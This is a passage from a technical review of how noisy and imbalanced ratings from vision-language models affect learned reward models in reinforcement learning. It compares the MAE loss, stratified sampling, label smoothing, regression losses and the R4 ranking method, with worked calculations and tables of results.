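where j is the rating the rater gave. With the same 6.7% error rate, the push from the wrong rating in the example falls to 0.34, because the loss treats a mistake by the rater as a possible explanation. The matrix can also describe a strict or lenient rater. But Zhang and Sabuncu point out that it is usually unknown and hard to estimate accurately. Even with the correct matrix, a network that can memorise its training data gets the lowest loss by fitting the noisy labels.

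In RbRL with k = 1, label smoothing has little effect because the probabilities never come near the 93.3% ceiling. It only slightly weakens the push on the extreme grades. With three equal classes, smoothing has the same effect on the slope of the loss as moving the midpoint of "bad" from 0.17 to 0.20 and that of "good" from 0.83 to 0.80, with "average" unchanged. With k = 30 and fixed boundaries, the effect is much larger, since "bad" segments would settle near a return of 0.22 instead of moving towards 0. The failure of label smoothing on Drawer Open could therefore be due to a small k as much as to a poor estimate of the error rate.

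## Using both corrections together, and what the tests show

ERL-VLM uses stratified sampling to address data imbalance and the MAE loss to address label noise. Stratified sampling works best when the rare ratings are correct, and the MAE loss works best when no rating is rare. When ratings are both imbalanced and noisy, stratified sampling can worsen the effects of the noise, and the MAE loss can worsen the effects of the imbalance.

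### How balancing multiplies wrong ratings

When success is rare, even a fairly accurate rater's "good" ratings are mostly wrong, as in the earlier *OSCAR* example. If 20 of 1,000 segments are successes, a rater that answers "good" or "bad" and is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures will rate 18 successes and 98 failures "good". Only 15.5% of those 116 ratings are right.

The table shows what a batch with equal shares of "good" and "bad" ratings contains at different success rates.

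| Segments that are successes | "Good" ratings that are right | Failures in a balanced batch with a "good" rating | Wrong ratings in a balanced batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.5% | 46% | 42% |
| 10% | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| 30% | 79% | 18% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

With ordinary random batches, the last two columns would be 10% in every row. Balancing therefore does the most damage early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds and the data is most skewed. A better rater reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 99% accuracy and 2% successes, a third of the "good" ratings would still be wrong, and a quarter of the failures in a balanced batch would be rated "good".

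In return, the reward model trains on more real successes, which make up 7.9% of the balanced batch in the first row instead of 2%. But it learns less from each one. In RbRL with two grades, the midpoints of the classes are always 0.5 apart, so the average pushes on a success and a failure with the same return differ by k times the difference in how often they are rated "good". With k = 1, the pushes differ by 0.80 in a random batch and 0.53 in a balanced one.

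### When the majority is still right

Balancing doesn't make most failures look like successes, provided the rater is better than chance. Let a be the share of failures that the rater calls "good", b the share of successes that it calls "bad", and g the share of "good" ratings in the whole dataset. In a balanced batch, failures have more "bad" than "good" ratings if

$$\frac{a}{g} < \frac{1-a}{1-g}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to } a < g$$

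Similarly, successes have more "good" than "bad" ratings if g < 1 − b. Since g is a weighted average of a and 1 − b, it lies between them. Both conditions therefore hold if a < 1 − b, which means the rater calls successes "good" more often than it calls failures "good".

Balancing can also correct the noise from a rater who calls most successes "bad". Suppose the rater calls 60% of successes "bad" and 2% of failures "good", and 2% of segments are successes. A model trained on random batches with the MAE loss would learn to call successes "bad", because most of them are rated that way. In a balanced batch, 96% of the successes are rated "good" and 58% of the failures are still rated "bad", so the model would learn the correct rating for both.

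These majorities are reliable only with plenty of data. With the 90% accurate rater and 2% successes, balancing makes each "good" rating count as much as 7.6 "bad" ones. If seven failures look almost the same, there is a 52% chance that the rater wrongly calls at least one of them "good", and a single "good" rating outweighs six "bad" ones. In random batches, the "good" ratings would outweigh the "bad" ones only if the rater got at least four of the seven wrong, which has a 0.3% chance of happening.

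If exactly one of the seven is wrong, a flexible classifier trained on balanced batches with cross-entropy would give the group a 56% probability of "good". With the MAE loss, which follows the majority, it would give 100%. But if the network learns from failures in general instead of from small groups, the majority is "bad", at 54%, and the MAE loss turns that into a confident and correct "bad". The combination can correct rating errors or make them worse, depending on how many similar segments the network treats alike.

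### How the MAE loss neglects rare ratings

Consider an ordinary two-grade classifier early in training, when it can't yet tell images apart and gives every image the same probability q of being "good". If a share s of the ratings is "good", the average push on the score for "good" is

$$\text{cross-entropy: } s - q \qquad\qquad \text{MAE: } 2q(1-q)(2s-1)$$

With s = 2%, the cross-entropy push stops when q reaches 2%, but the MAE push is negative at every q between 0 and 1, so the classifier keeps moving towards predicting "bad" for everything. Once q has fallen to 0.001, the push from a correct "good" rating has a strength of 0.999 under cross-entropy and 0.002 under MAE. The Adam optimiser would enlarge such small gradients, but it would also enlarge those from the "bad" ratings, which are 49 times as numerous.

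If the shares are equal, s is 0.5 and the MAE push is zero, so the drift towards "bad" disappears. Stratified sampling can therefore prevent a collapse that the MAE loss would otherwise make more likely. This is a reason to use the two together.

In RbRL the effect is milder when k is small. With k = 1 and the earlier example's batch of 500 "bad", 8 "average" and 4 "good" ratings, the model gives an image in the middle of the scale a probability of 0.28 for "good" and 0.45 for "bad". Compared with cross-entropy, the MAE loss reduces the influence of a "good" rating relative to a "bad" one by about 40%. With a large k, it could remove almost all of the rare grade's influence.

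### Evidence from image classification

Researchers in image classification have studied this conflict in long-tailed datasets, which have a few common classes and many rare ones. According to *CARE* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), methods for long-tailed data assume correct labels and can amplify mistakes in the rare classes, while methods for noisy labels assume classes of roughly equal size and tend to discard rare examples.

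Many noise methods rely on the small-loss trick, which treats an example as correctly labelled if the network already fits it well. *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution* (2022) points out that the loss falls faster for common classes, so the trick risks discarding most of the rare examples. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise*, attribute the failure to networks' tendency to mistake rare classes for common ones, and instead judge labels by the distance between learned image features. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification*, compare the network's predictions on lightly and heavily altered copies of an image.

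The MAE loss is a gentler form of the small-loss trick, since it reduces the influence of ratings to which the model assigns low probability but keeps them in the data. The results for that trick are therefore relevant to ERL-VLM, though they don't test the MAE loss itself.

Li and colleagues compare many methods on a version of CIFAR-100 with corrupted labels and classes of unequal size. The table gives test accuracy under a pattern of label errors they call joint noise. The ratio is the size of the largest class relative to the smallest.

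| Method | Designed for | 10:1, 10% wrong | 10:1, 50% wrong | 100:1, 10% wrong | 100:1, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | neither | 48.5% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 14.2% |
| MiSLAS | imbalance | 57.7% | 40.6% | 41.0% | 21.8% |
| Co-teaching | noise | 45.6% | 25.3% | 30.6% | 13.5% |
| Sel-CL+ | noise | 55.7% | 44.9% | 37.5% | 28.6% |
| RCAL | both | 57.5% | 44.4% | 41.7% | 30.3% |

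Co-teaching, which uses the small-loss trick, did slightly worse than plain cross-entropy in all four of these settings. Sel-CL+ was also designed only for noise but did much better, so noise corrections don't always fail on skewed data. MiSLAS, which corrects only imbalance, helped throughout.

Balancing was less successful when the errors were uniform. With a 10:1 ratio and 40% wrong labels, plain cross-entropy reached 34.5%. Logit adjustment, which balances classes by adding a term for their frequency to the network's scores, reached only 29.1%. Uniform errors give many images from common classes the labels of rare ones, as in the "good" and "bad" example above.

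Logit adjustment gave a very different result with CLIP, a large network already trained on images and captions. At a 100:1 ratio with half the labels wrong under joint noise, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 63.8% to 75.3%. It also helped CLIP by 1.7 points in the uniform case where it had hurt the other network. Good image features may let a network treat similar images alike, so a few wrong labels matter less. ERL-VLM's reward model for MetaWorld is a small network with four convolutional layers, so it may behave more like the other network than like CLIP. The comparison is limited, however, because CIFAR-100 has a hundred unordered classes and a reward model has only a few ordered grades.

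### Checking the rare ratings more strictly

Where the errors are can matter more than how many there are. Li and colleagues trained CLIP with logit adjustment on a dataset in which half the labels were wrong, and then on three corrected versions of it:

| Labels | Wrong labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original noisy labels | 50% | 79.5% |
| Corrected without regard to class size, first setting | 24% | 79.6% |
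| Corrected without regard to class size, second setting | 25% | 76.8% |
| Corrected with CARE | 28% | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 0% | 84.8% |

Halving the number of wrong labels did not help in one case and hurt in another. CARE left more errors overall but gave the best result of the three corrections. Li and colleagues attribute this to more accurate labels in the rare classes, where 73% of the uncorrected labels were wrong, compared with 36% in the common classes.

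CARE combines the existing label with two predictions from CLIP, one based on class names and one on image features adapted to the task. It requires closer agreement for rare classes. In the published example, a class with 500 images counts as a candidate if it is among a predictor's top four guesses, but a class with 50 images must be among the top two. CARE relabels images as evidence accumulates, recounts the images in each class, and only then balances the classes.

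Reward learning could use a similar order, with the rare ratings checked before they are repeated. In the example with 1,000 segments, a second rater with the same accuracy could recheck only the 116 "good" ratings. If its errors were independent of the first rater's, it would confirm the "good" rating for about 16 of the real successes and 10 of the failures, raising the share of correct "good" ratings from 15.5% to 62%. A third check on the remaining 26 would raise it to 94%. Together the checks would add only 14% to the number of queries, but they would also discard 3 or 4 of the 18 successes.

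Independence is the difficult condition to meet, and a model from another developer is more likely to meet it than a second query to Gemini. The calculation also assumes that every failure is equally likely to be mislabeled. If most raters rate the same half-open drawer as a success, the checks will confirm the wrong label.

### The four versions of ERL-VLM

Luu and colleagues tested their corrections on the three MetaWorld tasks, with three runs per version. The four versions cover every combination of the loss and the balancing:

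| | Ordinary random batches | Stratified batches and weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Plain RbRL | "No MAE" |
| MAE loss | "No stratified sampling" | Full ERL-VLM |

This is a good design for studying a conflict between corrections, because it shows whether the MAE loss helps more or less once the batches are balanced. But the results appear only as learning curves with a shaded band for the standard deviation, and any interaction is hard to quantify without a table of final success rates.

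Luu and colleagues report that both corrections improved performance. The MAE loss helped most, and balancing helped particularly on Sweep Into and Drawer Open. So any conflict between the corrections was smaller than their combined benefit, at least with these tasks and this rater.

Label noise alone doesn't explain which tasks benefited from balancing. Gemini's ratings were 90% accurate on Sweep Into and only 65% accurate on Drawer Open, yet balancing helped on both. The ratings on Soccer were about as accurate as those on Drawer Open, but Luu and colleagues don't single out Soccer as a task where balancing helped. The success rate during training may matter more than the rater's accuracy, since the base-rate problem fades quickly once an agent begins to succeed. If noise tolerance explains the benefit of the MAE loss, the benefit should be greatest on Drawer Open and Soccer, where the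 ratings were least accurate, but Luu and colleagues don't discuss whether it was.

The test also leaves out ALFRED, where "good" ratings stay rare throughout training. Balancing would have the most imbalance to correct there, and wrong "good" ratings, such as those for the tomato in the fridge, would do the most damage.

Another difficulty is that each version's agent supplies the segments for its own ratings, so a version that does well early gets more successes to learn from. The curves therefore show how a correction affects the whole loop, which is what matters in practice, but not how much better the reward model learns from the same ratings. Training all four reward models on one stored set of ratings and comparing their outputs with the simulator's record could measure this without new queries to the VLM.

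Label smoothing, the alternative to the MAE loss, failed on Drawer Open, but it was tested only on that task and at one smoothing rate. The result is therefore weak evidence about how label smoothing would perform with a better-chosen rate.

On a drawer task with a real robot arm, the full method succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 37% for training with a reward only at the end of each demonstration and 23% for imitating the demonstrations. The test didn't include a version without the corrections, so the result supports the use of VLM ratings but doesn't show what the corrections contributed.

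### The MAE loss with preference labels

Two tests of the MAE loss used preference labels instead of ratings. These labels have no rare class, so the tests measure how well the loss handles noise without imbalance. In one of them, the RL-VLM-F test by Luu and colleagues described in the previous section, the MAE loss helped only slightly.

The other comes from Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Reward shaping adds an extra reward to guide an agent that otherwise gets one only on reaching its goal. Müller and Kudenko train a network on a VLM's preference labels and turn its output into a potential Φ, an estimate of how close a state is to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

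$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel over an episode, so the extra reward can speed up or slow down learning but can't change which policy is best.

They trained with cross-entropy and with MAE on four MetaWorld tasks, with five runs for each result, and found that the two losses performed similarly. They suggest that this is because the rater, a 16-billion-parameter version of the openly available VLM Ovis2, tended to choose whichever image came second. They measured this tendency by asking about every ordering of pairs from 100 images per task:

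| Task | Second image preferred | Labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Button-press | 81% | 59.4% |
| Window-open | 94% | 54.7% |
| Drawer-open | 93% | 47.7% |
| Door-open | 89% | 48.5% |

An unbiased rater would choose the second image about half the time. Always choosing the second image would give 49.5% accuracy, so the labels for the last two tasks were no more accurate than that.

In training the reward model, this bias has much the same effect as the more arbitrary noise that Müller and Kudenko contrast it with. The training program presents each pair in random order, and the reward model scores each image separately, with no input showing which came second. A label that depends only on position is therefore effectively random to the reward model. If nearly all labels are random in this way, they contain almost no information, and no loss can recover what is missing. This explains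 the lack of a difference on drawer-open and door-open better than it explains the result on button-press. About 41% of the button-press labels were wrong, which is below the 50% limit in the noise theorem for two classes, but the MAE loss still brought no clear gain.

The shaping method is also an insensitive test, because its agents receive the true reward for reaching the goal, so a poor potential does not necessarily ruin the policy. In a separate experiment on door-open, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM with simulated labels of known accuracy. Agents still learned to solve the task when every label was wrong, and more accurate labels mainly made them learn faster. A difference between two losses would have to be fairly large to show up under these conditions.

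The same team used another model, Qwen3-VL, for three tasks in a simulated kitchen. Its labels were 60–75% correct and showed much less position bias. The MAE loss would have had a better chance of helping on those tasks, but the loss comparison didn't include them.

Neither test contradicts the result for ratings. Each rating concerns a single segment, so a VLM's preference for the second image can't affect it, and the MAE loss acts on different probabilities in RbRL. But if the MAE loss worked well with ratings mainly because it tolerates VLM mistakes, it should also help with preference labels, at least when they are reasonably accurate. The weak results with preference labels add to the doubts raised by the calculations for k = 1.

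*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the ERL-VLM researchers, uses a different remedy for wrong labels. Its method, PLARE, trains a policy directly on preference labels. To handle wrong labels, the researchers tuned dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. They also ran the underlying training method with oracle labels, which are assumed to be correct. Average success over four MetaWorld tasks was 70% with Gemini's labels and 78% with oracle labels. The figures were 85% and 87% on Drawer Open, and 66% and 84% on Sweep Into.

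A comparison like this gives a rough upper limit on what noise correction could achieve. The ERL-VLM test includes no such comparison. Running plain RbRL on correct ratings from the simulator would show how much of its instability comes from wrong ratings and how much from skew or from the loss itself.

### What three runs can establish

Each point on a MetaWorld curve in the ERL-VLM test averages three runs of ten episodes each. If an agent's true success rate is 70%, chance variation across 30 episodes alone gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Differences between runs add to this error, because some agents find the goal early and others don't.

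Suppose final success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. The table shows how far apart two versions' average success rates would have to be for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard t-test.

| Runs per version | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 34 points |
| 5 | 22 points |
| 10 | 14 points |

Three runs can therefore reveal a large effect, such as the difference between an agent that learns a task and one that fails completely. They are much less useful for ranking two corrections that both help. Showing that the full method beats plain RbRL takes less precision than showing that the MAE loss matters more than balancing.

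Evaluation methods can also change a result more than a correction does. In the PLARE comparison, where agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, RL-VLM-F succeeded 67% of the time on Drawer Open and 65% on Sweep Into. In *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where agents could explore, it reached 100% on both tasks and on Soccer. The *VLM-AR3L* figures come from the best saved version of each of three agents, tested on five episodes. When every serious method scores 100%, the test can't show which is better.

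Chen and colleagues also found instability that neither imbalance nor a particular rating scale can explain. They trained a reward model on preference labels and applied it to the same expert demonstration after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps, and the rewards differed substantially. They attribute this to new states continually entering the training data and shifting the reward scale for old ones. A second model that predicted only whether the agent had made progress between two moments gave more consistent results. Some of the instability in plain RbRL could have the same cause, in which case correcting the ratings would not remove it.

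### Other raters and later comparisons

All the simulated ERL-VLM experiments used one rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and other raters make very different numbers of mistakes. Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of several models' preference labels on the same three MetaWorld tasks, with 100 queries per task:

| Model | Soccer | Sweep Into | Drawer Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 87% | 84% |
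| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 81% | 65% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 65% | 79% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55% | 52% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The figures come from preference labels by mostly small models released in 2024 and 2025, so they don't carry over to ratings from current models. But they show that changing the rater can turn a moderately noisy dataset into a useless one. A correction that suits Gemini's errors may have no signal to recover from a rater with 50% accuracy, and few errors to correct from a much better one. The relative importance of imbalance and label noise would also change, since the harm from repeating rare ratings depends on how many of them are wrong.

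The simulation also makes rating easier. Luu and colleagues removed the robot arm from the MetaWorld images so that Gemini could see the object clearly. A real robot's arm often hides the drawer handle or the puck, which could cause errors absent from these tests.

Later work offers little independent evidence on the corrections, because it tends to compare against RL-VLM-F or ready-made reward models. Chen and colleagues reran RL-VLM-F but not ERL-VLM. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) did the same with a newer rater, GPT-5.6 Luna, which ranked three to five images at a time. Its best version averaged 86% success on MetaWorld tasks, so a different model can supply useful feedback there. However, a ranking has no rating classes to balance. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) includes a rating model, RoboReward, but it was trained in advance, so the results don't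 test stratified sampling or the MAE loss on new ratings collected while an agent trains.

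## Training on rating scores by regression

Unlike RbRL, regression treats each rating as a number, and training usually reduces the average squared difference between predictions and ratings over the dataset. Regression uses no class boundaries or rescaling within a batch, so a batch containing only "bad" ratings causes no special problem and moves every prediction towards the same number. Skewed and wrong ratings still cause other problems.

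### What skew does to the error

Suppose 95% of segments have a rating of 1 and 5% have a rating of 5. Here are the errors of three reward models on this data:

| Prediction for the 1s | Prediction for the 5s | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

The first model always predicts the average rating. Its squared error is only 0.76, but an agent can't learn from it because every segment gets the same reward. The third model has the highest error on both measures, even though it ranks every success above every failure. A low error on skewed ratings is therefore poor evidence that a reward model is useful. The collapsed regression baseline of Wang, Sun and colleagues, described earlier, may have been like the first model.

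Squared error can still move the network away from predicting 1.2 for every example. At that prediction, each 5 pulls upwards with a strength of 7.6 and each 1 pulls downwards with a strength of 0.4. The two groups balance only as long as the network can't distinguish them. Skew is a greater danger with absolute error on the score (a different loss from the MAE loss on class probabilities), because every example pulls with the same strength. The 1s outnumber the 5s by 19 to 1, so the prediction settles at 1.

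Balanced sampling greatly increases the error of a constant prediction. With equal numbers of 1s and 5s, the best constant is 3, and its squared error is 4. But a model trained this way no longer predicts the average rating. If the rater gives a 5 to 20% of a group of similar images and a 1 to the rest, a model trained without balancing predicts their average, 1.8. With balancing, it predicts 4.3, because each 5 counts as much as nineteen 1s.

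### Remedies from imbalanced regression

Researchers in other fields have developed corrections for skewed numerical labels in tasks such as estimating a person's age from a photograph. *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025) sorts recent methods into four groups: resampling the data, smoothing the labels, adjusting the network's internal features and reweighting the loss.

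*Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2021) proposes label-distribution smoothing, which is based on the idea that a network can learn about a rare label from examples with nearby labels. The method spreads each label's count over its neighbours and uses the smoothed counts to set the weights. For example, in a set of 1,000 ratings with 900 1s, 50 2s, 30 3s, 15 4s and 5 5s, plain inverse-frequency weighting gives a rating of 5 a weight 180 times that of a 1, and a rating of 2 a weight 18 times as large. If each grade keeps half of its count and passes a quarter to each neighbour, these ratios fall to 74 and 1.8.

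The smaller weight on a 5 limits the damage when that rating is wrong. But the weight on a 2 falls almost to zero, on the assumption that the network already learns about 2s from the many 1s. That would be a problem early in training, when the difference between a 1 and a 2 may be the only sign of progress. *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) also points out that the weights grow without limit as the smoothed count approaches zero, so users have to cap them.

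*Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (2022) builds the skew into the loss. On a scale with a few grades, where f_j is the share of ratings with grade j and ŷ is the prediction, the loss for a rating y takes the form

$$L = -\log \frac{f_y\, e^{-(y-\hat{y})^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j f_j\, e^{-(j-\hat{y})^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

The constant σ sets how far ratings typically stray from the prediction. The formula accounts for the large number of 1s, so they don't pull the prediction down. In the 95–5 example, the best prediction for images the network can't tell apart rises from 1.2 to 3. One version estimates the label distribution during training, which would suit an agent whose ratings change as it learns. Nobody seems to have published a test of either method in reward learning.

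### What wrong scores do

With enough data, a network trained on squared error predicts the average rating of each kind of segment. If a rater swaps 20% of the true 1s and 5s, the best predictions become

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 4.2$$

The gap between failure and success shrinks from 4 to 2.4, but the order survives. The same happens with uniform noise on a longer scale. If the rater errs with probability η and all wrong grades are equally likely, the average rating of a segment that deserves grade i is

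$$\mu(i) = \left(1 - \frac{n\eta}{n-1}\right) i + \frac{\eta S}{n-1}$$

where n is the number of grades and S is their sum. With five grades and 20% errors, the predictions run from 1.5 to 4.5 in equal steps. The factor in front of i is the one that multiplies the clean loss in the proof for symmetric losses. Ordinary squared error therefore keeps the order under uniform noise up to the same limit, without a special loss.

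Shrinking every reward by the same factor doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length, but it can slow learning. SAC, for instance, adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, and smaller rewards can make that bonus count for more.

Predicting the median rating minimizes absolute error. In the swapping example, 80% of the ratings of each kind of segment are correct, so the median restores the predictions to 1 and 5. The drawback, as with the MAE loss, is that a group of images with 40% 5s and 60% 1s gets the same prediction, 1, as a group with 10% 5s and 90% 1s. Squared error would predict 2.6 and 1.4.

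With little data, squared error is also more sensitive to single mistakes. When the prediction is 1.8, a wrong rating of 5 produces a gradient four times as large as a correct rating of 1, while under absolute error the two gradients are equal in size. Squared error gives rare ratings more influence whether they are right or wrong, so the choice between the losses depends on whether it is worse to underweight correct rare ratings or to fit wrong ones.

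### When errors reverse the order

When a VLM's errors depend on the image, a model trained on its ratings can score a failure above a success. Suppose the VLM gives a 5 to 70% of images in which the gripper rests beside a closed drawer's handle, and a 1 to the rest. It gives a 5 to only 60% of images in which the drawer is open but the arm hides part of it, and a 1 to the rest. A model trained with squared error predicts 3.8 for the failure and 3.4 for the success. With two grades, this reversal occurs whenever the chance of overrating the failure and the chance of underrating the success add up to more than one. A model trained with absolute error predicts 5 for both, so it no longer ranks the failure higher, but it can't distinguish the two. If the VLM gave a 5 to only 40% of the successes, the model trained with absolute error would predict 5 for the failure and 1 for the success.

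The VLM's overall accuracy may still be high, because such images can be a small part of the data. But an agent is trained to maximise predicted reward, so it may learn to produce these images.

Balancing can cause a reversal that ordinary training would avoid. Take a dataset on a scale of 1, 3 and 5 with these images:

| What the image shows | Share of images | Ratings | Prediction, ordinary batches | Prediction, balanced batches |
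|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed drawer, gripper elsewhere | 85% | all 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Closed drawer, gripper beside handle | 5% | 70% 1, 30% 5 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Half-open drawer | 8% | all 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Open drawer | 2% | all 5 | 5 | 5 |

Only 1.5% of the ratings are wrong, and ordinary training puts the scores in the right order. But balanced batches give the rare 5s so much weight that the model scores a closed drawer with the gripper beside it well above a half-open one. Here the conflict between balancing and noise described in the previous section affects the order of the scores as well as their scale.

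### Compressed scores in video reward models

One would expect skewed or noisy ratings to produce a narrow range of predicted scores, but other causes can too. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li et al., 2026) compared the scores of six reward models for AI-generated videos with human ratings. VideoReward and VideoScore-v1.1 gave mostly low scores, while VisionReward and VideoScore2 gave many near the top. UnifiedReward's scores formed several narrow peaks. Q-Scorer's scores covered more of the range but still didn't match the human distribution.

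The six models use different scales, and Tang and colleagues converted all the scores to a range of 1 to 5 for display, which could account for some of the shifts. They attribute the compression to the lack of explicit scoring criteria. They don't report how skewed each model's training ratings were, so we can't tell from the comparison whether imbalance contributed.

Their experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM, show that compression can arise without any training on ratings. They asked it to score 240 videos, with or without a rubric (a written list of criteria). They took the score either from the model's text or from the probabilities it gave to the digits 1 to 5, averaged into an expected score. They also checked whether the scores ranked 240 pairs of videos correctly:

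| Rubric | Source of score | Average score | Standard deviation | Pairs with different scores | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Text | 4.75 | 0.20 | 58 | 93% |
| No | Probabilities | 4.19 | 0.26 | 239 | 80% |
| Yes | Probabilities | 4.42 | 0.47 | 240 | 75% |
| Yes | Text | 4.65 | 0.28 | 76 | 74% |

The human average was about 3.65. Using the probabilities removed nearly all the ties, so the model had information about quality that its written scores lacked. Adding the rubric to the probability method widened the range by 83% but didn't improve the ranking of pairs, so a wider range doesn't prove that the reward is better.

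Tang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 480 pairs of videos. The model first used fixed rubrics from Gemini 3.1 Pro and then learned to write its own. Training rewarded it for scoring the preferred video higher and penalised the absolute error in the gap between the two scores. The standard deviation rose from 0.46 to 1.33, and the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.24 to 0.51. They trained on gaps partly because regression on absolute scores can easily overfit such a small dataset.

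*Z-Reward* (2026), a method for scoring images generated from text, also has the model predict a probability for each grade and uses the expected score. The probabilities distinguish a confident 3 from uncertainty between 1 and 5, which a single predicted number can't do. But if the model learns these probabilities from noisy ratings, the expected score shrinks just as it does with squared error.

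### Combining classification and regression

Wu and colleagues kept the RbRL loss and added a regression loss on the same predicted return. The regression target for a segment with rating y is

$$R = \log\Bigl(1 + \alpha \sum_t y\Bigr)$$

where the sum counts the rating once for every step of the segment and α is 0.5. They chose the logarithm because it compresses large targets and keeps the gradients stable. They considered this important because most early ratings are low.

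The logarithm spaces the grades very unevenly. With 50-step segments and six grades numbered from 0, the targets are 0, 3.26, 3.93, 4.33, 4.62 and 4.84. The gap between the lowest two grades is about twice as large as all the other gaps combined. This may help when most attempts fail, but it leaves little difference between the targets for good and very good behaviour. The logarithm also limits the size of the gradients, but it does not balance the data, because the number of ratings in each grade stays the same.

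The regression part uses the raw return, so the combined loss changes if every predicted reward rises by ten. It can therefore fix the level of the reward, which RbRL's loss can't. The method learns how much weight each part gets:

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{cls}}}{2\lambda_{\text{cls}}^2} + \log \lambda_{\text{cls}} + \frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_{\text{reg}}^2} + \log \lambda_{\text{reg}}$$

Wu and colleagues interpret a small λ as confidence in the corresponding part of the loss. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best λ² equals the current loss, so each part gets a weight inversely proportional to its loss. This could be misleading on skewed ratings, because a regression model that always predicts the average can have a low loss, which would then get more weight.

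They tested the method on six simulated control tasks, with two to six grades, 2,000 ratings and ten runs per setting. It consistently beat RbRL. With a suitable number of grades, it also beat an agent trained on the true reward in all six tasks, although this comparison favours the method because it uses the best of five settings. Learned weights usually did better than equal weights or either loss alone, with exceptions on Cartpole-balance and Walker, where the differences were small.

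The experiments used synthetic ratings based on cut-offs in the true reward, although the paper's title refers to "human ratings". They show that adding regression to RbRL can help when the ratings are correct, but they don't test wrong ratings. No version used evenly spaced targets, so the contribution of the logarithm is unknown.

### Squared error on ranks

Kharyal and colleagues avoid the question of spacing by applying squared error to ranks. Their method, R4, computes its loss as follows:

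1. The program draws one trajectory from each rating class.
2. The reward model predicts the return of each trajectory.
3. A sorting algorithm ranks the returns, with 0 for the lowest.
4. The loss compares each trajectory's rank with the number of its class:

$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \bigl(\text{rank}(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\bigr)^2$$

If three trajectories with ratings 1, 2 and 0 get the ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Ordinary ranks change only when two returns swap places, so they provide no gradient. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually as returns move closer together or further apart. The program draws 64 sets of trajectories for each update because a single set can give a biased gradient.

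If all the ratings in a batch are "bad", there is nothing to rank, so the loss can't create the arbitrary differences that RbRL does. But drawing equally from every class still repeats rare examples. If a class has only one trajectory, that trajectory appears in all 64 sets, and so does any error in its rating.

R4 also reduces the skew by using a finer scale for early ratings. In the simulated walking task, the first 40 ratings used 16 classes, eight of them for returns below 100 out of 1,000. Later ratings used ten classes, three of them for returns below 100.

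### The guarantee and its conditions

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimises the R4 loss exactly when it gives a higher return to the better-rated of any two training trajectories with different ratings. The solution set is "complete", because it includes every such function, and "minimal", because it includes no others. The proof assumes that all ratings are correct, that the network can represent the rater's true reward function, and that the sorting algorithm returns exact ranks. A second theorem allows rank errors of up to 0.45 with three classes and 0.39 with five.

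The guarantee covers only the order of the rated trajectories. It doesn't determine how much better a "good" trajectory should be, how to order trajectories with the same rating, or how the reward behaves on new segments. Two reward functions can both satisfy it and lead to different policies.

They also prove that the rater's true reward function need not minimise the RbRL loss. The proof relies on the inaccurate claim about class midpoints discussed earlier, but the conclusion still holds because RbRL pushes the returns of the lowest and highest classes towards 0 and 1, and a true reward function need not place them there. Their objection that RbRL requires someone to specify class boundaries is weaker, since White and colleagues compute them from the rating counts. R4 itself has a setting, the smoothness of the soft ranks. On one task, 83% of runs with smoothness values between 0.065 and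 1 learned a successful policy.

They show that when ratings are wrong, the loss pulls each trajectory's rank towards its average rating, and conclude that R4 learns the right order unless noise reverses the average ratings. This analysis leaves out the effect of sampling one trajectory per class, which matters when errors depend on the image. In the drawer example above, the average ratings are in the right order, but 43% of the images rated 5 show a closed drawer with the gripper beside the handle. If each kind of image has a single predicted return, the R4 loss is 0.29 with the correct order and 0.03 with those failures ranked above half-open drawers, so R4 would learn the wrong order.

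### How R4 compares with RbRL

The table shows final returns in the tests where both methods learned from a fixed set of ratings. Higher is better, including for the negative numbers.

| Task | Ratings | R4 | RbRL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Simulated, balanced | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | Simulated, balanced | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 |
| Half Cheetah | Simulated, balanced | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 |
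| Reacher | Seven people, imbalanced | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
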